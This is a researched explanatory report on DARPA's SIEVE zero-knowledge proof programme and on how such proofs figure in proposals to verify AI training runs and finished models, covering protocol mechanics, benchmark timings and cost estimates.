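# DARPA SIEVE and zero-knowledge proofs in proposals to verify AI training and models

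## What is a zero-knowledge proof, and what did DARPA's SIEVE programme achieve?

A zero-knowledge proof is a protocol that lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Its main practical use so far has been in cryptocurrencies. In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation (SIEVE), a research programme to make such proofs work for much larger and more complicated statements. Zero-knowledge proofs are also discussed in AI governance, because a developer could in principle use one to show that a model or its training run obeys a rule while keeping the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and training data secret.

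### Three properties and a worked example

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. FBK, an Italian research foundation, lists the three properties that define it in the documentation of its cryptographic software:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both parties follow the protocol, the verifier ends up convinced.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier.
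- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true. The test is whether someone without the secret could fabricate a record of the exchange that looks just like a real one.

A small example shows all three at work. It uses arithmetic modulo 23, in which only the remainder after division by 23 counts. The public puzzle is to find a number x such that 5^x leaves the remainder 8. The prover claims to know x, and does: it is 6, since 5^6 is 15,625, or 679 times 23 plus 8. One round of the protocol goes like this:

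1. The prover picks a random number r from 0 to 21, say 3, and sends the remainder of 5^3, which is 10.
2. The verifier flips a coin.
3. On heads, the prover reveals r, and the verifier checks that 5^3 really leaves 10. On tails, the prover reveals r + x, here 9 (less 22 if the sum goes above 21), and the verifier checks that 5^9 leaves the same remainder as 10 × 8. Both leave 11.

Someone who does not know x can prepare for only one side of the coin. To pass on tails, a cheat picks the final answer first, say 4, and works backwards to an opening number that fits, which is 12, because 5^4 and 12 × 8 both leave a remainder of 4. If the coin then lands heads, the cheat needs an r for which 5^r leaves 12, which is the same kind of puzzle as finding x. So a cheat has a one-in-two chance of passing each round. The chance of passing twenty rounds is about one in a million, and of passing forty,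 about one in a trillion.

The cheat's trick also explains why the verifier learns nothing about x. Anyone who knew the coin flips in advance could write out a flawless record of all forty rounds without knowing x, so the record cannot reveal x. With a modulus of 23, the verifier could find x by trying all 22 candidates, but real systems use numbers so large that no computer could try them all.

### From programs to circuits

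The protocol works only because the prover has to send the 10 before the coin lands. Larger proofs use a commitment for the same purpose. A commitment is a short value, often a hash, that fixes data in advance without revealing it. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file that produces the same string, so a prover who has sent the hash cannot swap the data later. Mixing random digits into the data before hashing it stops the verifier from guessing the contents and checking the guess against the hash.

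Most statements worth proving are about a computation, which provers write as a circuit, a fixed network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers and pass on the result. For a claim to know two factors of 91, the main part of the circuit is a single multiplication gate that takes the secret values 7 and 13 and outputs 91. The prover commits to the secret numbers in the circuit, then answers random challenges that would expose any gate whose output does not match its inputs.

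Ordinary programs loop, branch and use memory, so they do not translate directly into a fixed circuit. *Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a SIEVE-funded compiler that converts programs in C, C++ and Rust into a form that a circuit can check. It translates the program into instructions for a very simple imaginary processor. The prover runs the program privately and supplies the processor's state after every step as secret input. For each step, a block of the circuit looks up the current instruction, computes the next state and compares it with the state the prover supplied. Another part of the circuit takes the list of all memory reads and writes, sorted by address and time, and checks that every read returns the value last written to that address.

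This is expensive, and the reason is secrecy itself. The verifier must not find out which instruction ran at which step, so in the basic design every block has to contain the machinery for every possible instruction. Dividing the gate counts that Cuéllar and colleagues report by the number of steps gives between 5,000 and 13,000 multiplications to check one elementary step of a program. (Additions cost next to nothing in a protocol like theirs.)

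The work grows in proportion to the number of gates, because the two parties must process each one. On a 128-core server, a circuit of 26.7 million multiplication gates took 3 minutes 40 seconds, one of 673 million took 1 hour 22 minutes, and one of 17 billion took 36 hours 45 minutes and 460 gigabytes of communication. Each gate took roughly 7 to 8 microseconds at every size. Speeding up a proof therefore requires processing each gate faster or using a smaller circuit. One way to shrink the circuit is to remove computation that involves no secrets, which both parties can do openly. For the largest program, this reduced the steps to be proved from 25 million to 1.3 million.

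### What DARPA asked for

DARPA published the solicitation, *Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation (SIEVE)* (2019), on 12 July 2019, with Joshua Baron as programme manager. In the launch announcement, DARPA's *Generating Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Defense Capabilities* (2019), Baron gave the example of a bank withdrawal, where the system must establish that the account holds enough money without access to the balance. The programme aimed to handle far larger statements, of "billions of gates or more", including ones about chance events and about programs whose execution path nobody can predict.

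Proofs built for cryptocurrencies have to be short and very quick to check, and they generally consist of a single message. In exchange, the prover has to do more work, which generally grows faster than the size of the statement. DARPA called that trade-off unacceptable for highly complex statements and asked for proofs whose resource requirements grow no faster than the statement. In return, it let the prover and verifier exchange many messages and accepted that, for some defence uses, a proof that took a day on powerful computers and a fast network might be good enough. DARPA ruled out special-purpose chips and statements of interest mainly to cryptocurrencies.

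DARPA planned for SIEVE to run for 48 months from April 2020, in phases of 18, 18 and 12 months. Some teams would turn real problems into circuits and others would build the proof systems, with a common file format so that any circuit would run on any system. A separate strand worked on proofs that would withstand quantum computers. The programme set demanding speed targets of under 10 microseconds per gate on a modern desktop in the first phase, under 1 microsecond in the second and under 0.1 in the third.

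DARPA grouped the uses it had in mind for zero-knowledge proofs under software, computation and what it called sociotechnical interactions. A prover might show that a program has an exploitable flaw, that a particular actor carried out a cyber attack, or that a computation complies with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The only machine learning example was a proof that someone built a classifier from allowable data, without revealing the data. DARPA did not list treaty verification or arms control. It did remark that the US government had found it hard to communicate verifiably about its cyber capabilities without releasing sensitive information, which resembles the arms inspector's problem, but it did not make that comparison itself.

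Galois, a software research company in Portland, Oregon, won the largest of the awards with published figures. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks Stealth Software to help advance trusted computing and cryptography* (2020) put it at 12.6 million dollars, while the official notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *HR001120C0085*, gives 12,752,707 dollars. DARPA later raised the ceiling to almost 15.9 million. Stealth Software Technologies of Los Angeles received 8.5 million, according to the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Apr. 30, 2020* (2020). The award to the security firm Trail of Bits rose from 6.1 million to 7.1 million, according to HigherGov's *HR001120C0084*. Two academic teams received 4 million each, one for proofs in legal settings and one for quantum-secure protocols. Boston University's *BU RISCS Researchers Win Two Grants from DARPA* (2020) names Goldwasser, a co-inventor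 of zero-knowledge proofs, as leader of the second. These five awards total about 39 million dollars, including the increases. The whole programme cost more, because DARPA also funded others, including the research institute SRI.

### Proving a flaw without disclosing it

SIEVE's most prominent demonstration addressed a long-standing dispute in computer security over how to disclose software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw can publish it, which helps attackers, or tell only the software's maker, who may do nothing. With a zero-knowledge proof, the researcher can prove publicly that the flaw exists without revealing the details. In April 2021, a year into the programme, DARPA's *Researchers Demonstrate Potential for Zero-Knowledge Proofs in Vulnerability Disclosure* (2021) announced that two teams had done this.

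Galois began with GRIT, a small tool that converts images for the Game Boy Advance. For one type of image, GRIT sets aside no memory for a colour palette but still copies one in if the file contains it, so it writes past the end of its allotted memory. The prover's secret is an image file that triggers the error. The verifier learns that some input causes a memory error within about six thousand steps, but not which input or where in the code the error is.

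Trail of Bits worked at a lower level, on the machine code of a microcontroller common in embedded devices. Its researchers locked a smart lock, opened it with an exploit, and proved, without disclosing the exploit, that it worked. Their proofs for several kinds of flaw took 23 to 256 seconds to verify on a desktop computer.

The hardest case was Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the library that encrypts much of the web's traffic. A client can send an OpenSSL server a short text along with its length, and the server sends the text back. Affected versions did not check the stated length against the real one, so a client that overstated it also received whatever came next in the server's memory, sometimes other users' passwords. To prove the leak, Cuéllar and colleagues added to OpenSSL a few lines of code that any verifier can inspect. This code labels each password with the connection it arrived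 on and registers a leak if the password goes out on a different connection. The malicious request is the secret input. The verifier learns that OpenSSL leaks data within 1.3 million steps, but gets no direct indication that the echo function is involved.

Two cautions from this work apply beyond software bugs. The proof hides the secret input, but the statement is public and reveals the type of flaw, an upper limit on the number of steps, and sometimes a list of program features that the exploit does not touch. Cuéllar and colleagues say that the field still needs a formal way to measure this leakage. The statement also has to mean what the verifier thinks it means. In the memory-error proofs, the prover chooses where the program's data sit in memory. Without checks, a dishonest prover could make two blocks overlap and so produce a valid proof of an error that would never occur in a real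 run. The compiler's designers saw this and added checks against it.

All three flaws that Galois used in its demonstration were already public and had long been fixed. The proof for FFmpeg, a video library, also required someone to divide up the program by hand.

### How much faster the proofs became

Galois' *SIEVE*, a summary of the company's part in the programme, gives timings, with dates, for the same three programs. The 2023 results from Cuéllar and colleagues fall in between.

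| Program | Earliest timing | Cuéllar and colleagues, January 2023 | March 2024 | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 17 min (October 2020) | 3 min 40 s | 1 min 33 s | 11.0 times |
| FFmpeg | 1 h 47 min (April 2021) | 1 h 22 min | 10 min 29 s | 10.2 times |
| OpenSSL | 2 days 23 h (April 2022) | 36 h 45 min | 7 h 45 min | 9.2 times |

On these figures, the improvement was one order of magnitude, a good result for two to three and a half years' work, though the engineer James Parker describes "orders of magnitude improvements" in Galois' *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs*. DARPA's own targets implied a hundredfold gain per gate between the first phase and the last. If the OpenSSL circuit still had 17 billion gates in March 2024, the final run took about 1.6 microseconds per gate, roughly sixteen times DARPA's target for the last phase. This estimate is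 rough because Galois gives neither the gate count nor the hardware for the later runs, and part of the gain may have come from smaller circuits.

The size goal is easier to judge, because a proof about 17 billion gates meets the target of billions. Galois also applied the method outside software security. With General Electric, it proved properties of a hardware design without revealing the design. With the Estonian firm Cybernetica, it built a tool that lets drivers who received a subsidy for an electric car prove that they met its conditions without handing over their travel history. They had to drive at least 80,000 kilometres in four years, 80 percent of them inside Estonia.

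### Proof software with fewer places to go wrong

A protocol that is secure on paper can still fail because of a coding error. SRI worked on that risk. In *Machine-checked ZKP for NP-relations*, Almeida, Barbosa and colleagues (2021) produced the first machine-checked implementation of a well-known method called "MPC-in-the-Head". The prover splits the secret into shares, gives them to several imaginary participants and simulates their joint computation. The prover then commits to everything each participant saw, and the verifier picks a few participants at random to inspect. If the claim is false, the participants' records contain a contradiction, and repeated inspections make the verifier more likely to find it, as with the coin flips in the example above.

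The team wrote both the protocol and its security argument in EasyCrypt, a language in which a computer can check every step, and then generated the running code from that text instead of programming it by hand. Early code of this sort was very slow. SRI reports that a second paper made it 3,000 times faster than previous verified versions, about as fast as unverified code written by hand. The team has released the results as an open-source library, EVOCrypt. The guarantee covers the proof protocol, but people still have to check whether a given circuit states the right claim, as with the overlapping memory blocks.

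## Do the main AI verification proposals cite SIEVE?

The two texts most often linked with the idea do not cite SIEVE. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) does not mention zero-knowledge proofs. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers them but judges them too slow for the main task. Some later proposals invoke such proofs but cite academic papers on machine learning. Searches for SIEVE together with AI governance turn up no proposal that names the programme, although they could have missed a footnote in one of the longer reports.

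### Verifiable claims without zero-knowledge proofs

By 2020 more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but outsiders had few ways to tell whether an organisation followed its own. Brundage and colleagues proposed that developers instead make verifiable claims, which are statements precise enough that evidence could show them to be false. Their examples of developers' claims include a promise to follow stated rules on data use, which an auditor could check, and a promise to act in society's interests, which is much harder to define precisely.

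They accept a looser standard of proof than cryptographers do, expecting evidence to make most claims more or less likely, not certain. They borrow a method from nuclear and aviation safety in which an engineer sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects the two. A zero-knowledge proof would fit into this scheme as very strong evidence for a very narrow claim, but they warn that specific properties are easier to verify than the general ones that society cares about. For example, nobody knows how to write a circuit for "this model is safe", although one can express "the training data contained none of these files".

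The report recommends ten mechanisms under three headings:

- Institutions: outside audits, red teams (people who attack a system to find its flaws), rewards for reporting bias and safety problems, and the sharing of incidents.
- Software: audit trails, research into how models reach their outputs, and privacy-preserving machine learning.
- Hardware: security features for AI chips, precise measurement of computing power, and more computing power for academics.

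Zero-knowledge proofs would belong in the report's discussion of privacy-preserving machine learning, where a passage on encrypted computation lists three techniques. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data it cannot read. Secure multi-party computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their inputs. Functional encryption lets the holder of a key learn the result of one particular calculation on the data and nothing else. All three hide data from someone who takes part in the computation or receives its result. A zero-knowledge proof is instead meant to let a prover, who can see all the data, convince an outsider that the computation was correct. Brundage and colleagues come close to that purpose when they suggest that encrypted computation could let developers share sensitive models with auditors more safely.

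The hardware chapter comes closer still in its discussion of cloud computing. A customer who pays for a powerful model may want to check that the provider isn't secretly running a cheaper one. For this, the chapter cites SafetyNets, a 2017 method for checking that an untrusted cloud ran a neural network correctly. SafetyNets has the soundness of a zero-knowledge proof but not the secrecy.

For secrecy, the report mainly proposes trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run code in isolation and can attest which code they ran. In the one comparison it gives, they slowed the training of a small image classifier only slightly, from 12.3 to 12.9 minutes per pass through the data, though the protected version was slightly less accurate, at 90.8 percent against 92.4. But such protection, though available for ordinary processors, hardly existed for specialised AI chips. The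 chapter also describes an early form of compute verification. If a company owns more computing power than it reports having used on a project, an auditor can ask what the rest was doing.

The report leaves out SIEVE because it came too early, before the programme had any results to cite. It grew out of a workshop in April 2019, three months before DARPA announced SIEVE, and was published in April 2020, the month the programme was due to start. The report also leaves out zero-knowledge proofs in general, which timing does not explain, since cryptocurrencies were already using them.

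### Shavit's design for monitoring training

Shavit, then at Harvard, worked out in much more detail how a verifier could check the use of AI chips. The prover in this design is a company or state that owns large numbers of them, and the verifier is a regulator, another government or an international body. The rules might limit the total computation in a training run, forbid certain data, or require approval for models that score above a threshold on a test of dangerous abilities. The design assumes that the prover will cheat only if it can still appear to comply. It works as follows:

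1. At random moments, the chip's built-in software pauses the chip and takes a weight snapshot, a copy of the part of the model's weights in its memory. The prover stores the copy. The chip saves a hash of it where the prover cannot alter it, or sends the hash to a server that the verifier trusts.
2. The prover keeps a training transcript of every run, which consists of the settings, the data in the order used, and checkpoints (copies of the full set of weights at intervals). The verifier receives only hashes of these.
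3. The verifier inspects a random sample of chips, collects the hashes and looks for signs of tampering. A register of who owns each chip, kept up to date from the factory onwards, makes it hard to hide any.
4. For each snapshot, the prover names the transcript that accounts for it, and the two parties test whether that transcript is genuine by rerunning parts of the training.
5. Once a transcript has passed, the verifier checks whether the run it describes obeyed the rules.

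The snapshots have to happen at random times, because a prover who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just beforehand. One snapshot covers only a slice of the model, but that slice contains millions or billions of numbers. Repeating the run with the same settings, random seed and data will produce almost the same numbers, and a different training history is extremely unlikely to produce them, so a snapshot can identify the run it came from.

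Scientists also use the chips that train AI for other heavy computing, such as climate models, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to tell from the chip which kind of job is running. Until someone finds one, some chips have to be exempt, and the guarantee covers only the chips that the prover agrees to have monitored.

### Why a training transcript is hard to verify

Shavit gives four reasons why repeating the whole run and comparing the result does not work as a test of a transcript. The prover will not share its data and weights. The repeat would take as much computation as the original. Tiny hardware differences make even two honest runs produce different results. The prover might also construct a false transcript that ends in the right weights.

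Proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021, checks part of a model's training to settle who owns the model. The real owner can produce a transcript of the training, which someone who stole the finished model would not have. The verifier checks that the initial weights look random, picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, and reruns only the training between them. Each rerun must end within a small distance of the recorded checkpoint, to allow for hardware noise. Other researchers have since devised forgeries that pass the original test.

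Shavit needs a stronger protocol, which he calls proof of training transcript. It must accept the true record of a training run and reject any record with substantially different data or settings. He considers such a protocol good if verification always takes little time and even the fastest forgery with more than a set chance of passing would take an enormous amount of time.

This appears to be "strictly harder" than proof of learning, because a prover hiding a forbidden run has the complete true transcript and can edit it, while a thief has the final weights and a set of training data in no particular order. The prover may also spend more. Proof of learning only needs to stop forgeries that cost less than training the model, but a government might be willing to pay double to train a banned model undetected.

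In a simple forgery, the prover could falsely claim that a snapshot shows a run's random starting weights. It could also present one long run as many short ones, each beginning where the last stopped, so that none exceeds the limit. To guard against both, every run must start from weights produced by a known random-number generator from a short seed, which the verifier can check later.

Another defence is to have the chip log a hash of the settings and training data before the run begins. The prover then cannot choose data to fit a snapshot, because no snapshot exists yet. This works less well for reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error and often generates its training data during the run, so there may be no list of data to commit to beforehand. This limitation matters more now than in 2023 because developers rely much more on reinforcement learning.

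The verifier has an advantage because the prover must commit to a transcript before knowing how the verifier will test it. The verifier can therefore build up a secret collection of tests. But this is weaker security than a zero-knowledge proof provides, because a secret test may lose its value once the prover learns of it, while a sound proof system remains secure even when a cheating prover knows the whole protocol. Shavit leaves finding a transcript test that is both efficient and provably secure as an open problem.

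### Too slow for the main task

The reruns need the prover's real data and weights, which the verifier must not see. A zero-knowledge proof would be one way to check the training without revealing them. Shavit instead chooses a trusted cluster, an isolated set of computers that both parties trust. The cluster confirms that the prover's files match the hashes supplied by the verifier, reruns the chosen stretch of training, compares the outcome with the snapshot, and reports only "passed" or "failed". It has no connection to the outside world and no permanent storage, so the prover's secrets stay inside. A neutral third party could run it, or the two sides could oversee it together. The same cluster can also test the finished model on agreed benchmarks.

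He rejects cryptography for this job twice. In his review of earlier work, he cites one paper on training a network securely across several parties and another on proving a network's output with a ZK-SNARK, the type of zero-knowledge proof common in cryptocurrencies. Such methods, he writes, "cannot yet be scaled to cutting-edge model training". An appendix on the trusted cluster names zero-knowledge proofs directly. They might solve the problem in principle, but in practice they cannot efficiently handle "long sequences of gradient updates on billion-parameter models". (A gradient update is one small adjustment of the weights during training.)

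A rough calculation with SIEVE's own figures supports him. Shavit puts the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, at 3.14 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, of which about half are multiplications. If a proof system met DARPA's most ambitious target of 0.1 microseconds per gate, and each multiplication took only one gate, the proof would take about 500 million years on one machine. Proving a random thousandth of the run would still take 500,000 years. Proof systems designed for neural networks do not have to check each multiplication separately, so a proof of training need not take this long. But the calculation shows that faster general-purpose circuits, SIEVE's main aim, would not be enough.

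The costs he considers acceptable are far lower than those of zero-knowledge proofs. He remarks that developers would accept an extra 1 percent on their computing bill much more easily than an extra 20 percent. The usual measure for zero-knowledge proofs is prover overhead, which is how many times more computation the proof takes than the original task.

In a footnote, he does suggest a small role for zero-knowledge proofs. To decide which stretches of training to rerun, the verifier may need to know how far the weights moved between two checkpoints. The prover could state the distance without proof, or use a ZK-SNARK to prove that two hashes belong to sets of weights that far apart. Calculating the distance means squaring the change in each weight, adding up the squares and taking the square root, which is far less work than one step of training. But the proof must also cover recomputing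 both hashes from the secret weights, so it would still be large for a model with billions of weights.

Another footnote describes how the verifier might avoid reruns. The verifier would ask for information that only someone with an authentic transcript could supply, such as a series of intermediate weights between two checkpoints, each performing a little better than the last. The prover would compute the answers in its own data centre. These requests resemble the challenges in a zero-knowledge proof, but without a mathematical guarantee. The answers would still have to go to a neutral cluster to stay confidential.

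Even a fast zero-knowledge proof would replace only part of the design. The verifier wants to know that no forbidden run took place, but a proof can only cover runs that the prover has disclosed. Evidence about undisclosed runs has to come from the chips themselves, so the logs, the inspections and the register of owners would still be necessary.

### A different DARPA programme

One early proposal, *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), cites a DARPA cryptography programme other than SIEVE. The report, written for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, refers to SafeWare, a programme to scramble software so thoroughly that nobody could work out how it functions. The two programmes are easy to confuse because Joshua Baron, who managed SIEVE, also wrote the SafeWare web page that the report cites. The word "sieve" does appear in the report, but as a verb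 for filtering instructions inside a weapon.

The report covers how an inspector could establish that an AI does not control a function such as firing in machines such as military drones. Mittelsteadt would open only the relevant parts of the machine to inspection and keep the rest secret. The inspector would keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a new one at the next visit. Alternatively, inspectors could keep a full working copy of the code, scrambled so that they could not learn how it works. But he notes that, according to DARPA, the best existing scrambling techniques took only about a day to crack. He also suggests a sensor that would use the faint radiation from a running processor to detect changes in its code, and cites DARPA-funded research that found malware this way more than 99 percent of the time.

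In this scheme, a matching hash shows that the code has not changed, but not what the code does, so someone has to read it at least once. With a zero-knowledge proof about the hashed code, the owner could in principle show that it has a required property without letting anyone read it. Mittelsteadt does not discuss this option.

### The proofs without the programme

By 2025, proposals for international agreements on AI commonly mentioned zero-knowledge proofs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists the 2020 report and Shavit's paper as earlier work and cites three 2024 papers on using ZK-SNARKs to audit AI systems confidentially. It gives more weight to trusted execution environments, which it describes as potentially "highly applicable" to such agreements. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites one paper on zero-knowledge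 proofs of training and another on proving what a trained network computed.

These citations show an interest in the kind of proof that SIEVE funded, but they do not show that the proposals draw on SIEVE itself. SIEVE's funding or methods may have influenced the cited papers, but that would have to be established for each paper.

Other proposals use cryptographic terms more loosely. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes "zero-knowledge work" by AI systems, in which an AI would examine sensitive material, for example to evaluate a rival's model, and release only a harmless conclusion. The report estimates that this is one to four years away, and cautions that models capable enough for a task may not be trustworthy and will have to resist attempts to manipulate them. This is not a zero-knowledge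 proof, because the other side has to trust the AI's judgement and there is no mathematical limit on what the conclusion reveals. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) is vaguer still, and suggests audit trails that are hard to falsify, "possibly using cryptographic techniques".

MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, an engineering design, gives the clearest statement of the current status of zero-knowledge proofs. The design aims to work without chips that both sides trust, which Shavit's cluster requires. Devices on the network record what goes in and out of the prover's AI servers, and a separate environment analyses the recordings. To make sure that neither part is used to cheat, the design relies on physical monitoring and on repeating computations to compare the results. Zero-knowledge proofs would replace the repeated computations "if and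 when they become viable".

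## What can be proved about a training run or a model today, and at what cost?

A developer can now prove in minutes that a committed language model with billions of weights produced a particular output. Nobody has yet proved the whole pre-training of such a model, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text. A design published in June 2026 would check random samples of pre-training, adding an estimated 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, but its most important component does not exist yet.

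### What a proof of training must show

In 2023 Garg, Goel and colleagues defined the zero-knowledge proof of training in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training*. The prover must show that a committed model results from running a stated training procedure on committed data. For a neural network, that breaks down as follows:

1. The prover commits to the training data, the starting weights and the settings, such as the order of the data.
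2. For each step, the proof shows that the batch of examples came from the committed data, that the model's errors on it follow from the current weights, and that the new weights follow from those errors.
3. The new weights become the starting point of the next step, so the prover cannot swap in others between steps.
4. The weights after the last step match the commitment to the finished model.

Thousands of separate proofs would be awkward to store and check. The usual remedy is recursion, in which the proof for each step also shows that the proof for the previous step was valid. The last proof then covers the whole chain and is no larger than the first.

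A commitment to the starting weights does not show that they were untrained, so a company could train in secret for months and present the result as its starting point. Shavit's rule that the weights must come from a known random-number generator would prevent this if the proof also covered how they were generated.

### Why floating-point arithmetic gets in the way

Most of the work in training is matrix multiplication, which proof systems can check without redoing it. Suppose a prover claims that the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), times the matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), gives the matrix with rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks random numbers, say 1 and 10, and multiplies the second matrix by them, which gives 65 and 87. Multiplying the first matrix by that result gives 239 and 543. Multiplying the claimed product by 1 and 10 also gives 239 and 543, so the claim passes.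 If the prover had written 51 instead of 50, the last number would have been 553 and the claim would have failed. For matrices with thousands of rows, this check takes thousands of times less work than repeating the multiplication.

The shortcut relies on exact arithmetic, which proof systems achieve by working with remainders, as in the puzzle modulo 23. AI chips use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits and round off the rest, so the order of additions matters. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, but adding the two 1s together first and then adding their sum gives 16,777,218. The two sides of the shortcut add in different orders, so they can give different results even when the chip worked correctly.

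Most systems avoid the problem by first converting the model to whole numbers. They have to trim the extra digits after each multiplication, and proving this step takes a lot of computation. The proof also covers a slightly different calculation from the one the chips performed. This mismatch may be acceptable for a single answer from a finished model, but it is a more serious defect when the verifier wants to know what a particular set of chips did.

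### From logistic regression to language models

Garg and colleagues built a proof of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, on 262,144 records with 1,024 features each. Ordinary training took about one second. Generating the proof took 70 minutes, excluding a preparatory phase that they did not time, so the prover overhead was more than 4,000 times. The whole proof was less than 350 megabytes, and checking the two timed phases took under half a minute.

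Kaizen (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, 2024) extended proofs of training to neural networks, using recursion to chain the steps. For an image classifier with 10 million weights and 16 images per step, it took 22 minutes to prove each step. The proof was 1.36 megabytes and took about a tenth of a second to check, however many steps it covered. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives Kaizen's time as about 15 minutes per step.

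At 22 minutes per step, a run of 100,000 steps would take 4.2 years to prove, even for this small model. Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's large language model from 2024, has about 40,000 times as many weights. If proving time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, the same number of steps would take about 170,000 years to prove, without accounting for the far larger amount of data in each step.

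Later systems handle much larger models by proving less. VeriLoRA proves one step of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) tested it on a model with 13 billion weights. A step on 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) took 5 minutes 27 seconds to prove and 47 seconds to check. VeriLoRA's developers report a prover overhead of about 1,000, but Xia and colleagues measured 5,000 to 11,100 on a model with 7 billion weights, with the highest figure for the longest text.

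### The June 2026 design for frontier training

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that proving training costs about 500,000 times as much as the training itself, so proving a $100 million run would cost $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang cite this estimate in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* and argue that it isn't necessary to prove every step. In their design, the prover commits to the work while doing it and later proves only the parts that the verifier picks at random.

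Before training, the prover publishes a hash that commits it to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the model and procedure. During training, the chips hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. A device on the network, ideally one that the verifier owns, also hashes the traffic between servers. This independent record makes it harder for the prover to invent a consistent history of a run that never happened. When the verifier picks a step, the prover reloads the stored weights, repeats the relevant computation on its own chips, and proves that the results match both the hashes and the declared procedure.

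The design has three types of proof:

- A genesis proof covers one training step from the starting weights, on examples that the verifier picks at random from the committed data. It ties the declared procedure to a real computation.
- Step proofs do the same for randomly chosen parts of the run, either during training or afterwards.
- An ex-ante attestation enforces a limit that the prover declared in advance, for example on total computation. Each step proof carries a running total and shows that it is still below the limit.

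The proofs check the floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed. They split each number into its sign, exponent and digits, and use whole-number equations to confirm that the chip multiplied, added and rounded correctly. One multiplication and addition takes about 90 such equations, which play the same role as the gates in SIEVE's circuits. Without the matrix shortcut, a complete check of one step of Llama 3.1 405B would need 5.5 × 10^18 equations. The verifier therefore samples 4,605 entries from most of the matrix products, which reduces the number to 2.6 × 10^13, about 1,500 times the number of gates in SIEVE's OpenSSL proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this sampled check would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost 14,000 dollars.

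If 1 percent of the entries in a matrix are wrong, the chance that 4,605 random samples all miss them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. That chance rises to 1 percent if a prover alters only 0.1 percent of the entries, and to 63 percent if the prover alters 0.01 percent. Nobody has worked out how small a change could still help a prover cheat.

The verifier also has to choose which steps to examine. For a run of 100,000 steps, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or several layers and 10 checks of full steps, for a total of $326,000. A prover who falsified 1 percent of the steps would get past the 10 full checks about 90 percent of the time, so detection would depend mostly on the narrower checks. Proving every step in full would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the assumed cost of the training.

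Even that figure is probably too low, because the estimate assumes 2,048 tokens per step. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train. At the usual six operations per weight per token, that is roughly 150 million tokens per step across 100,000 steps. A "full-step" proof at the quoted price would therefore cover only about 1/75,000 of a real step.

Limits on total computation are cheaper to enforce, at an estimated $15,000 to $25,000 per run, because large violations are easy to spot. If a prover trains on ten times the declared data, nine in ten batches come from outside the commitment, and checking two batches at random has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one of them. Extra training steps also show up as extra network traffic.

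### What exists and what is still a plan

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have measured some of the slowdown that verification causes for the developer. The prover's reruns must match the original results bit for bit, which chips do not normally guarantee. Ensuring that they match slowed the training of a 7-billion-weight model on eight chips by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. An early version of the hashing software added another 1.6 to 3.3 percent, which the team expects to reduce to between 0.5 and 1.5 percent.

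The proving costs are calculated estimates. The 90 equations per operation could turn out to be anywhere from 50 to 150, and the assumed proving speed may be optimistic. Nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass, the part of a training step that computes how to change each weight, in a language model's native floating-point arithmetic. The first goal is a model with only a million weights, and failure at that size would mean redesigning the protocol. There is also no stable way to match the traffic between servers to the values the chips hashed.

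Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list these among thirteen open problems and expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months. Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols*, a funding request for research with the same aim, describes the prototypes as future work.

The design also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models, both major parts of current practice. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token and selects them as it runs.

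### Proofs about finished models

Proofs about a finished model take much less computation because they leave out the training. Xia and colleagues convert published results to a time per token, but the comparison is only rough because the systems differ in hardware, number format and level of security.

| System | What it proves | Weights | Proving time per token | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
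| zkLLM | One pass over a 2,048-token text | 13 billion | 0.39 s | One A100 chip |
| DeepProve | A whole generated answer | 270 million | 0.69 to 0.94 s | Ordinary processors |
| Attestable | Generated text | 31 billion | 0.019 s | One H100 chip |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on a 512-token text | 13 billion | 0.26 s | One A100 chip |

Attestable's August 2026 figure of 53 tokens per second is by far the fastest. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, Attestable describes its results as alpha, with a limit of 16,000 tokens and whole-number arithmetic for the matrix multiplications.

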